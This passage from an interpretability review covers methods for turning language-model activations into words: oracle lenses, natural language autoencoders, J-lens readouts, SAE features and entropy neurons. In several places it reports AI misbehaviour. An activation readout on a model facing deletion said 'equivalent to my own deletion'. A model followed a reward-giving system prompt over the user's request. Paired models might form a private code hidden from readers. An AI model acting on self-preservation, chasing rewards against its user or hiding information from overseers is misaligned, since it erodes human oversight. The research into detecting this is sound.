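Nobody can list every phrase in advance, so Gurnee and colleagues train two further models for their oracle lens. The first, a reconstructor, learns to turn any phrase into the vector that a template would have given. They then freeze it and use reinforcement learning to train the second, the oracle, which takes an activation and outputs a short list of phrases. The oracle's reward depends on how well a non-negative sum of the phrases' vectors reproduces the activation.

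After training on Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in whitened activations on average. The rest may be things that phrases can't express or that this oracle failed to find. Whitening gives every direction equal weight, including many that hardly vary in the raw activations, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the model's thinking the phrases capture.

Some of the phrases are more informative than any single token. Those produced just before a function returned in buggy code included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed", which name both the bug and the error it would cause. At most positions the phrases looked like continuations of the text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar places they were sometimes comments on the situation. When an email announced that an AI system would be wiped, the oracle's output at the timestamp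 included "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", although continuations sampled from the model there contained only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". These are selected examples, and for two of the nine published prompts the researchers showed only the attempt, out of five, that gave the best reconstruction.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use no templates. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a verbalizer that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English and a reconstructor that turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study. After training on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, they explain 30–40% of the variance. Training them together on reconstruction raises this to 60–80%.

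The reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the bullet points carried the information. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Each change reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

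But a meaningful description can still be wrong. The descriptions made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. If the activation mostly encodes "Korean court history", naming a famous chronicle helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right vector, so the error hardly lowers the reward. A description can therefore identify an activation without explaining it, which is the distinction in the title of a critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

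Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and that claims which recurred at several positions were more reliable. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too inconsistent to use for checking any single claim. These findings concern claims about the text, which a reader can verify. The claims people most want to use, about what the model believes or intends, are harder to check.

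Interventions provide some evidence for those. In one test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't insert an odd number, so it probably changed something about how the model represented the reward. A similar edit, from "rabbit" to "mouse" in a planned rhyme, worked only about half the time.

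The oracle lens should be less prone to invention, because its reconstructor is frozen and can't adapt to patterns in the oracle's output. Gurnee and colleagues also suspect this. The oracle lens reconstructs activations less accurately than an NLA, perhaps because it captures only the verbalizable part of an activation, while an NLA attempts to capture all of it.

That difference matters for verbalizability because an NLA's verbalizer is a separately trained model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B English essays by writers with nine different native languages and asked it for each writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of this and similar questions about hidden attributes, the model answered better from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the document itself. This is decent evidence that the descriptions contain real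 information from the activations. It also means the model had information it failed to report when asked directly. Finding words that fit an activation therefore doesn't establish that the model could have produced them.

### One concept, several tokens

A concept can also have more than one token. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens readout contained the English tokens "big" and "bigger" along with the Chinese answer. Replacing the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the output to 长 ("long"), which shows that an English token's vector can determine a Chinese answer.

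If a counterpart had to be a single token that scored well above the rest, this concept would not have one, because "big", "bigger" and 大 all score highly. It seems more reasonable to group spellings, inflections and translations, and to ask whether the group scores well above other tokens. The grouping needs some care, because "bigger" adds a comparison that "big" lacks, and a researcher who groups tokens loosely enough can find a counterpart for almost anything.

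The researchers say that the model "in some sense" thinks in English here, and note that the token "Chinese" also appeared in the readout, as if to record the language of the reply. A more cautious interpretation is that the middle layers contain a language-neutral representation of largeness. If most of the text used to compute the J-lens was in English, a neutral direction would mostly have led to the word "big" and would get that label. The swap fits both interpretations. Computing the lens from Chinese text would help distinguish them. If the top token for the same activation became 大, the English label came from the averaging.

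### One token, several concepts

One token can also correspond to several concepts. The unembedding has one row for " bank", whether the text is about rivers or money, so any representation that makes the model output "bank" has to raise the same logit. Suppose the row is (1, 0), the river sense is the direction (1, 1) and the money sense is (1, −1). Each direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the row, which would be far above chance in a real model. The alignment criterion therefore gives both senses the same counterpart, even though their directions are at right angles to each other.

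Tokens that begin longer words or phrases are even more ambiguous, since "black" can be the start of "black hole", "black coffee" or "blackmail". The other tokens in a readout often help identify the sense, as "loan" or "river" would for "bank". But intervening on the vector for "bank" alone affects whatever its senses share, so a successful swap doesn't reveal which sense the model was using. In this case, a token counterpart identifies the word the model would output, but not the concept that would cause it.

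### Word form and meaning

If a word's form and meaning can vary independently like this, a model presumably needs to represent both. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) looked for both kinds of information in Llama-2-7b. Earlier work had identified attention heads that copy exact tokens from earlier in a text (token induction heads) and others that copy the meanings of words (concept induction heads).

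What a head copies depends on two of its weight matrices. V selects information from an activation, and O writes it into the residual stream. Their product OV is therefore a map from an activation to whatever the head would pass on. The researchers added up these maps for the 80 strongest concept heads:

$$L_{\text{concept}} = \sum_{\text{top 80 heads}} O V$$

They call this matrix a concept lens, which is unrelated to Gong and colleagues' method of the same name. The same sum over token heads gives a token lens. Neither lens has a vocabulary, so they produce transformed vectors instead of lists of tokens.

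Feucht and colleagues tested them with analogies of the king-and-queen type. They ran the model on "She travelled to Athens", kept the activation at the last token of the city's name, and did the same for Greece, China and Beijing. Then they checked whether Athens − Greece + China was closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. Accuracy was 47% with raw activations and 80% with the concept lens, which is about as accurate as the model's own answers when its prompt included five examples. For changes of form such as "code" to "coding", the token lens raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80%, according to their project page.

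The gains depended on matching the lens to the task, which makes them more convincing than a general improvement. The concept lens was better for capitals and family relations, and the token lens was better for changes in spelling. Adding up the maps of all the heads usually did worse than the better of the two lenses, with exceptions for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. Some tasks failed for reasons mostly unrelated to the lenses. For opposites, the analogy requires "possible" minus "impossible" to equal "impossible" minus "possible", which is true only if the difference is zero.

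This is good evidence that much of a word's activation concerns how the word is written, and that this part interferes with comparing meanings. It doesn't quite show that spelling and meaning occupy separate subspaces. With 80 heads each, both lenses have full rank, so neither completely discards any direction. Feucht and colleagues found that keeping only the 256 strongest of the 4,096 dimensions left accuracy intact, so each kind of information fits into a small part of the space, though these parts can still overlap. Making nouns plural worked with either lens, but making verbs plural worked only with the token lens, possibly because a verb's ending reflects agreement with its subject more than the verb's meaning.

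## Directions that no short list of tokens describes

"Black hole" has no single token, but a lens that scores phrases can still label that concept's direction. Other directions seem to match nothing that a lens produces. The best candidates are SAE features for small details of the text, directions for properties that a model uses without their names appearing in the readout, and directions that affect the scores of all tokens together.

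### Features with diffuse scores

Gurnee and colleagues sorted SAE features by lens kurtosis, a measure of how sharply a feature's J-lens scores peak on a few tokens. For a feature with direction f, token i gets the score s_i = v_i · f, where v_i is the token's J-lens vector. If s̄ is the average score over the vocabulary, the lens kurtosis is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{mean}\left[(s_i - \bar{s})^4\right]}{\left(\text{mean}\left[(s_i - \bar{s})^2\right]\right)^2} - 3$$

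Scores that follow a normal distribution have κ = 0. Because κ depends on fourth powers, a few extreme scores can raise it a lot. Suppose 50,000 tokens have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, except for ten related tokens that each score 20. Then κ is about 27.

One feature in the survey has κ = 20.9, at the 99.9th percentile. It is active on text about numeric constraints, such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", and its top tokens include "limits", "Limit" and "lím". The feature seems to represent the concept and not just a prediction of the next word, because the model isn't about to output "limit" in these places.

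Most features have a much lower κ. A feature for the loop variable in a for-loop that counts down has κ = 0.3, as does one for section headers in academic papers. A feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation has κ = 0.5. The top tokens for these three features have no apparent connection to the text that activates them.

A low κ is weaker evidence than it looks, because κ is an average over the whole vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token that scored ten standard deviations above the rest would be far beyond chance but would raise κ by only about 0.2. So κ = 0.3 doesn't rule out a single well-matched token. The irrelevance of the top tokens is better evidence.

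A high κ doesn't guarantee that a feature represents a concept either. Some features are active just before a particular token and make the model output it. Their scores peak sharply on that token only because it comes next. Gurnee and colleagues call these "motor" features. They count a feature as motor if the actual next token is among the feature's top ten lens tokens in more than 10% of the places where the feature is most active. This rule may also catch some features for concepts that people tend to name right away.

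After excluding motor features, the share of features that passed a kurtosis threshold peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. Some of the other 85% may still have a token counterpart, since that group includes the motor features and possibly some features with one strong token. But the dictionary examined at the middle layer had a million features, which is more than the number of tokens, so each feature couldn't have its own token.

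The low-kurtosis features also connect more weakly to the rest of the network. Gurnee and colleagues divided features into six equal-sized groups by κ and found which group contained the closest match to each neuron's input weights. In the early part of the middle layers, up to 42% of neurons matched a feature from the top 1% by κ, while 6% matched one from the bottom half. Chance would give about 17% for each group. Features that match few neurons can still be useful. A model may need only a few neurons to track a loop variable, whereas many computations could use the concept of a limit.

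SAE features are also imperfect units to count because, as Gurnee and colleagues warn, one feature may combine several representations that ought to be separate. In the example with ten high-scoring tokens, mixing two such directions equally would spread the peak over twenty tokens and lower κ from about 27 to about 13. Some diffuse features could therefore be blends of directions that each have a clear token counterpart.

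### Properties in use without their names

There is evidence that the model uses some other properties even when their names are missing from the readout. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model either to predict the next word of a passage or to name some property of the text, then gave it the same passage in both cases. In one passage, the next word had to be in the past tense. "Past" never appeared among the top J-lens tokens when the model was asked for the next word, but it did appear when the model was asked when the events took place.

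The same thing happened with parts of speech. The model correctly continued a passage with the adjective "unacceptable", but no word for "adjective" appeared in the readout. In tests of dialect, register, tone and grammatical number, the property's name likewise appeared at few or no positions until the model was asked for it. Its predictions still fitted the property every time. For example, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", so it must have had some information about the dialect.

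Gurnee and colleagues also looked for that information directly. They built probes for programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalization from differences in average activations, then removed the part of each probe that a sum of 25 J-lens vectors could best reproduce. The remainder of each probe still detected its property. A sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

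Interestingly, the remainder of this probe still distinguishes past from present well, even though the researchers deliberately removed its best token matches. Because of that removal, it would be circular to cite the probe's poor match to tokens as evidence that it has no token counterpart. The experiment also didn't intervene on the probe's direction, so although the model's predictions show that it uses tense, it may do so through a different direction.

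The same study also tested whether a property's name could rise in the readout when the text lacked the property. For example, the researchers showed the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. Across the four properties, such instructions typically raised the property's name in the readout by several standard deviations, while the probe readings stayed within about one standard deviation of the baseline. Text that actually had the property moved the probe readings by three to six standard deviations.

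One explanation is that the model represents what a text is separately from what someone has asked it to imagine. A simpler possibility is that the Python probe mostly detects Python syntax. The JavaScript function keeps its curly brackets whatever the instruction, so the output of such a probe wouldn't change. Either way, the word "python" in a readout doesn't mean that the model has misidentified the code as Python.

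The line-length experiment adds an intervention by changing the model's task. The model read passages whose lines all broke at about the same width, then did one of three things: continue the passage, say how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number. In Gurnee and colleagues' example, the J-lens showed no number tokens when the model continued the text, though the model still broke the line at roughly the right column. When asked for the length, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions.

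The researchers then swapped the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for the matching numbers in the sixties. The answer "46" became "65" and "F" became "S", but the line break did not move. An exact swap would have given "66", so the intervention was a little imprecise. Results were similar across eleven passages.

The number swap is unlikely to have failed because the vectors didn't work, since the same swap on the same kind of passage did change the model's answers. Without that result, the failure would normally be weak evidence, because number swaps at normal strength failed in all 48 of the study's trials on other questions. The model seems to have one representation of line length that controls the line break and to produce another, tied to number tokens, when it needs one to answer a question.

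Whether the first representation has a token counterpart depends on whether verbalizability is a property of information or of a particular direction. If it is a property of information, the representation has a counterpart, because the model can say "46" when asked. If it is a property of a direction, the representation probably doesn't have one, since the direction that controls the line break doesn't itself make the model more likely to say a number. The second reading fits the question about directions better, but it makes the criterion much harder to test, because researchers have to find the direction the model uses and not just ask the model a question.

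### Directions that set confidence

A direction can also matter to the output without favouring any token. The unembedding of GPT-2 Small has an effective null space of about a dozen directions that hardly change the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found the neurons that write to it by searching the last layer for neurons with unusually large output weights but nearly the same small effect on every token's logit. Training normally penalizes large weights, so these probably serve some purpose.

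These neurons work through the final normalization. Suppose the final vector h has coordinates that average zero, and a neuron adds a vector n in the null space, at right angles to h. The dot products with the token rows stay about the same, but the vector gets longer. LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, so each logit becomes approximately

$$z_i' \approx z_i \, \frac{|h|}{\sqrt{|h|^2 + |n|^2}}$$

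If n is √3 times as long as h, every logit is halved. If the logits are 12 for "king" and 10 for "queen", and no other token is plausible, halving them lowers the probability of "king" from 88% to 73%. "King" still ranks first, but the probabilities are more spread out. Entropy measures this spread, so researchers call these neurons entropy neurons.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in prediction error over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the measurement while holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed greatly for six entropy neurons. For some of these six, most of the effect disappeared when the divisor was fixed. They also found entropy neurons in models from several families, including LLaMA2 7B.

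Neither the logit lens nor the J-lens would identify what such a direction does. The J-lens takes derivatives of the final vector before normalization, so it misses the effect on the divisor, and the unembedding then gives the direction a score near zero on every token. "Uncertain" would be a reasonable description of the effect, but the arithmetic does not connect the direction with the token "uncertain". Stolfo and colleagues studied the effect on the next token, which leaves open whether the model uses these directions when it says that it is unsure.

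Entropy neurons may affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* tested cases in which the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Disabling entropy neurons switched the model from relying on one to relying on the other more often than disabling any of 100 random sets of neurons did. Rescaling alone can't change which token ranks first, so some of these neurons probably also influence the ranking.

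Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change the logits in proportion to the log of each token's frequency. Such a neuron adds c · log f_i to the logit of token i, where f_i is the token's frequency in text, and so multiplies the token's odds by f_i^c. With c = 0.5, a token 10,000 times as common as another gains a factor of 100 over it. This moves the prediction towards the overall frequencies of tokens, which is a sensible guess when the context gives little information.

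A logit-lens readout of a token-frequency direction would put very common tokens such as "the" at the top. The direction represents a trend across the whole vocabulary rather than any one of those tokens, and a list of ten tokens would hide that trend. Such directions can have a large effect on the logits. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found that the direction with the largest singular value in LLaMa2's unembedding closely tracks token frequency.

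Cancedda mainly studied the other end of the range, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, which he calls the dark subspace. He found that models use it mainly to support attention sinks, though he had expected them to store long-range information there, where it wouldn't interfere with next-token prediction. The weights an attention head gives to earlier positions have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to copy from somewhere. Such a head often attends to the marker at the start of the text, which serves as the sink. The vector at that position therefore has to attract attention without affecting the prediction much.

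In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMa2, a feed-forward block near the start of the network writes a very long vector at this position, almost all of it in the dark subspace. The vector stays there until the last few layers. Cancedda tested its role by removing parts of the stream right after that block. When he removed the part that was darkest for both the embedding and the unembedding, the model continued a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska with repetitive fragments. The model wrote a coherent paragraph about grizzly bears when he removed a similar share of directions but kept the dark subspace.

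In another test, he exchanged the dark parts of activations between different texts. The marker's activation is identical in every text, so the exchange left it unchanged, and it didn't cause the sharp rise in prediction error that removing the dark subspace had caused. This is good evidence that the sink accounts for most of the damage. This result doesn't contradict Xu's finding that directions with small singular values help decide between leading candidates, because Xu changed only the last layer's activations, and the model has erased the sink vector by then.

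### Neurons with partly nameable inputs

The directions discussed so far are ones that a model writes or a researcher computes. A neuron's input weights are also a direction, and the neuron becomes active when the activation contains enough of it. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tried to name these directions in a model with the same layout as GPT-2 Small, without training a second model.

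The unembedding would be a poor guide to what a neuron in an early layer responds to. Oskin instead put each candidate token into the same position in many texts and averaged the vectors that arrived at the neuron's layer. The dot product of a token's average vector with the neuron's input weights predicts how strongly the token drives the neuron. For the eight strongest tokens, these predictions recovered the true set at a rate of 58.9%, about 37 times chance, but they did worse than chance farther down the list.

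A neuron can respond strongly and predictably to certain tokens without having a good name. Only a bit more than a quarter of what drove a neuron came from tokens that the embedding groups into a category. According to Oskin, the rest has no name in the vocabulary because it consists of concepts that the model builds itself.

That conclusion seems too strong. The unnamed part separated into grammatical categories when Oskin sorted it by which earlier component supplied it. English has names for these categories, even if the tokens in each aren't close together in the embedding. The result shows that categories based on the embedding miss most of what drives these neurons. Grouping the same inputs differently might give many of them ordinary names.

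### Why a readout may be unreadable

Gurnee and colleagues say that most J-lens readouts in the middle layers make sense, but some don't. They don't know whether the unreadable ones are due to noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise. The lens could also have systematic errors that more data wouldn't fix.

Noise is the easiest of these to check, by computing two lenses from different sets of prompts and seeing whether the top tokens change. Going from ten prompts to 1,000 improved the J-lens only modestly, so having too few prompts is unlikely to explain most failures in the middle layers. The top tokens for directions with very weak average effects could still depend on which prompts are used.

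When a lens fails systematically, its output can look like noise. Oskin found a correlation of −0.02 between the scores of connected neurons when he scored the sending neuron through the unembedding and the receiving neuron in its own layer's coordinates. The correlation was +0.28 when he scored both in the receiving layer's coordinates. Early layers pose a similar problem for the J-lens. The residual stream there must still contain information about the current word, yet the readouts are mostly unintelligible. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens can't read it.

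A direction can lack a short name even when the lens is working properly. For example, "the first digit of a page range in a citation" is a good description, but no token expresses it and people rarely write the phrase. Phrase-level readouts can help with some of these concepts, but they are less likely to find a description that the model would almost never produce. A feature may therefore still be possible to describe in words even if these readouts don't find a description.

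Readers can also miss meaningful content. The token "lím" in the readout for limits might look meaningless to someone who doesn't know that it begins the Spanish word "límite". The connection is easy to see with "limits" and "Limit" beside it, but a list of only such fragments could look like noise. If the same odd tokens keep appearing in similar contexts, it is worth asking someone with other languages or expertise about them.

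Which explanation is most plausible depends on the case. For tense and line length, the J-lens found the right words in the same passages when the question required them, so noise and an unfamiliar word are both poor explanations. More likely, the model was using the property in a form that the lens doesn't detect. For entropy neurons, the low scores are correct, and there may be no word to find, because the direction has the same effect on all tokens.

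The diffuse SAE features are the hardest to judge. They might be blends, they might need longer descriptions, or the lens might average away their effects. Interventions would help. For example, if adding the loop-variable feature changed how a model continued a countdown loop but did little elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the feature is real and specific, even if its top tokens were meaningless.
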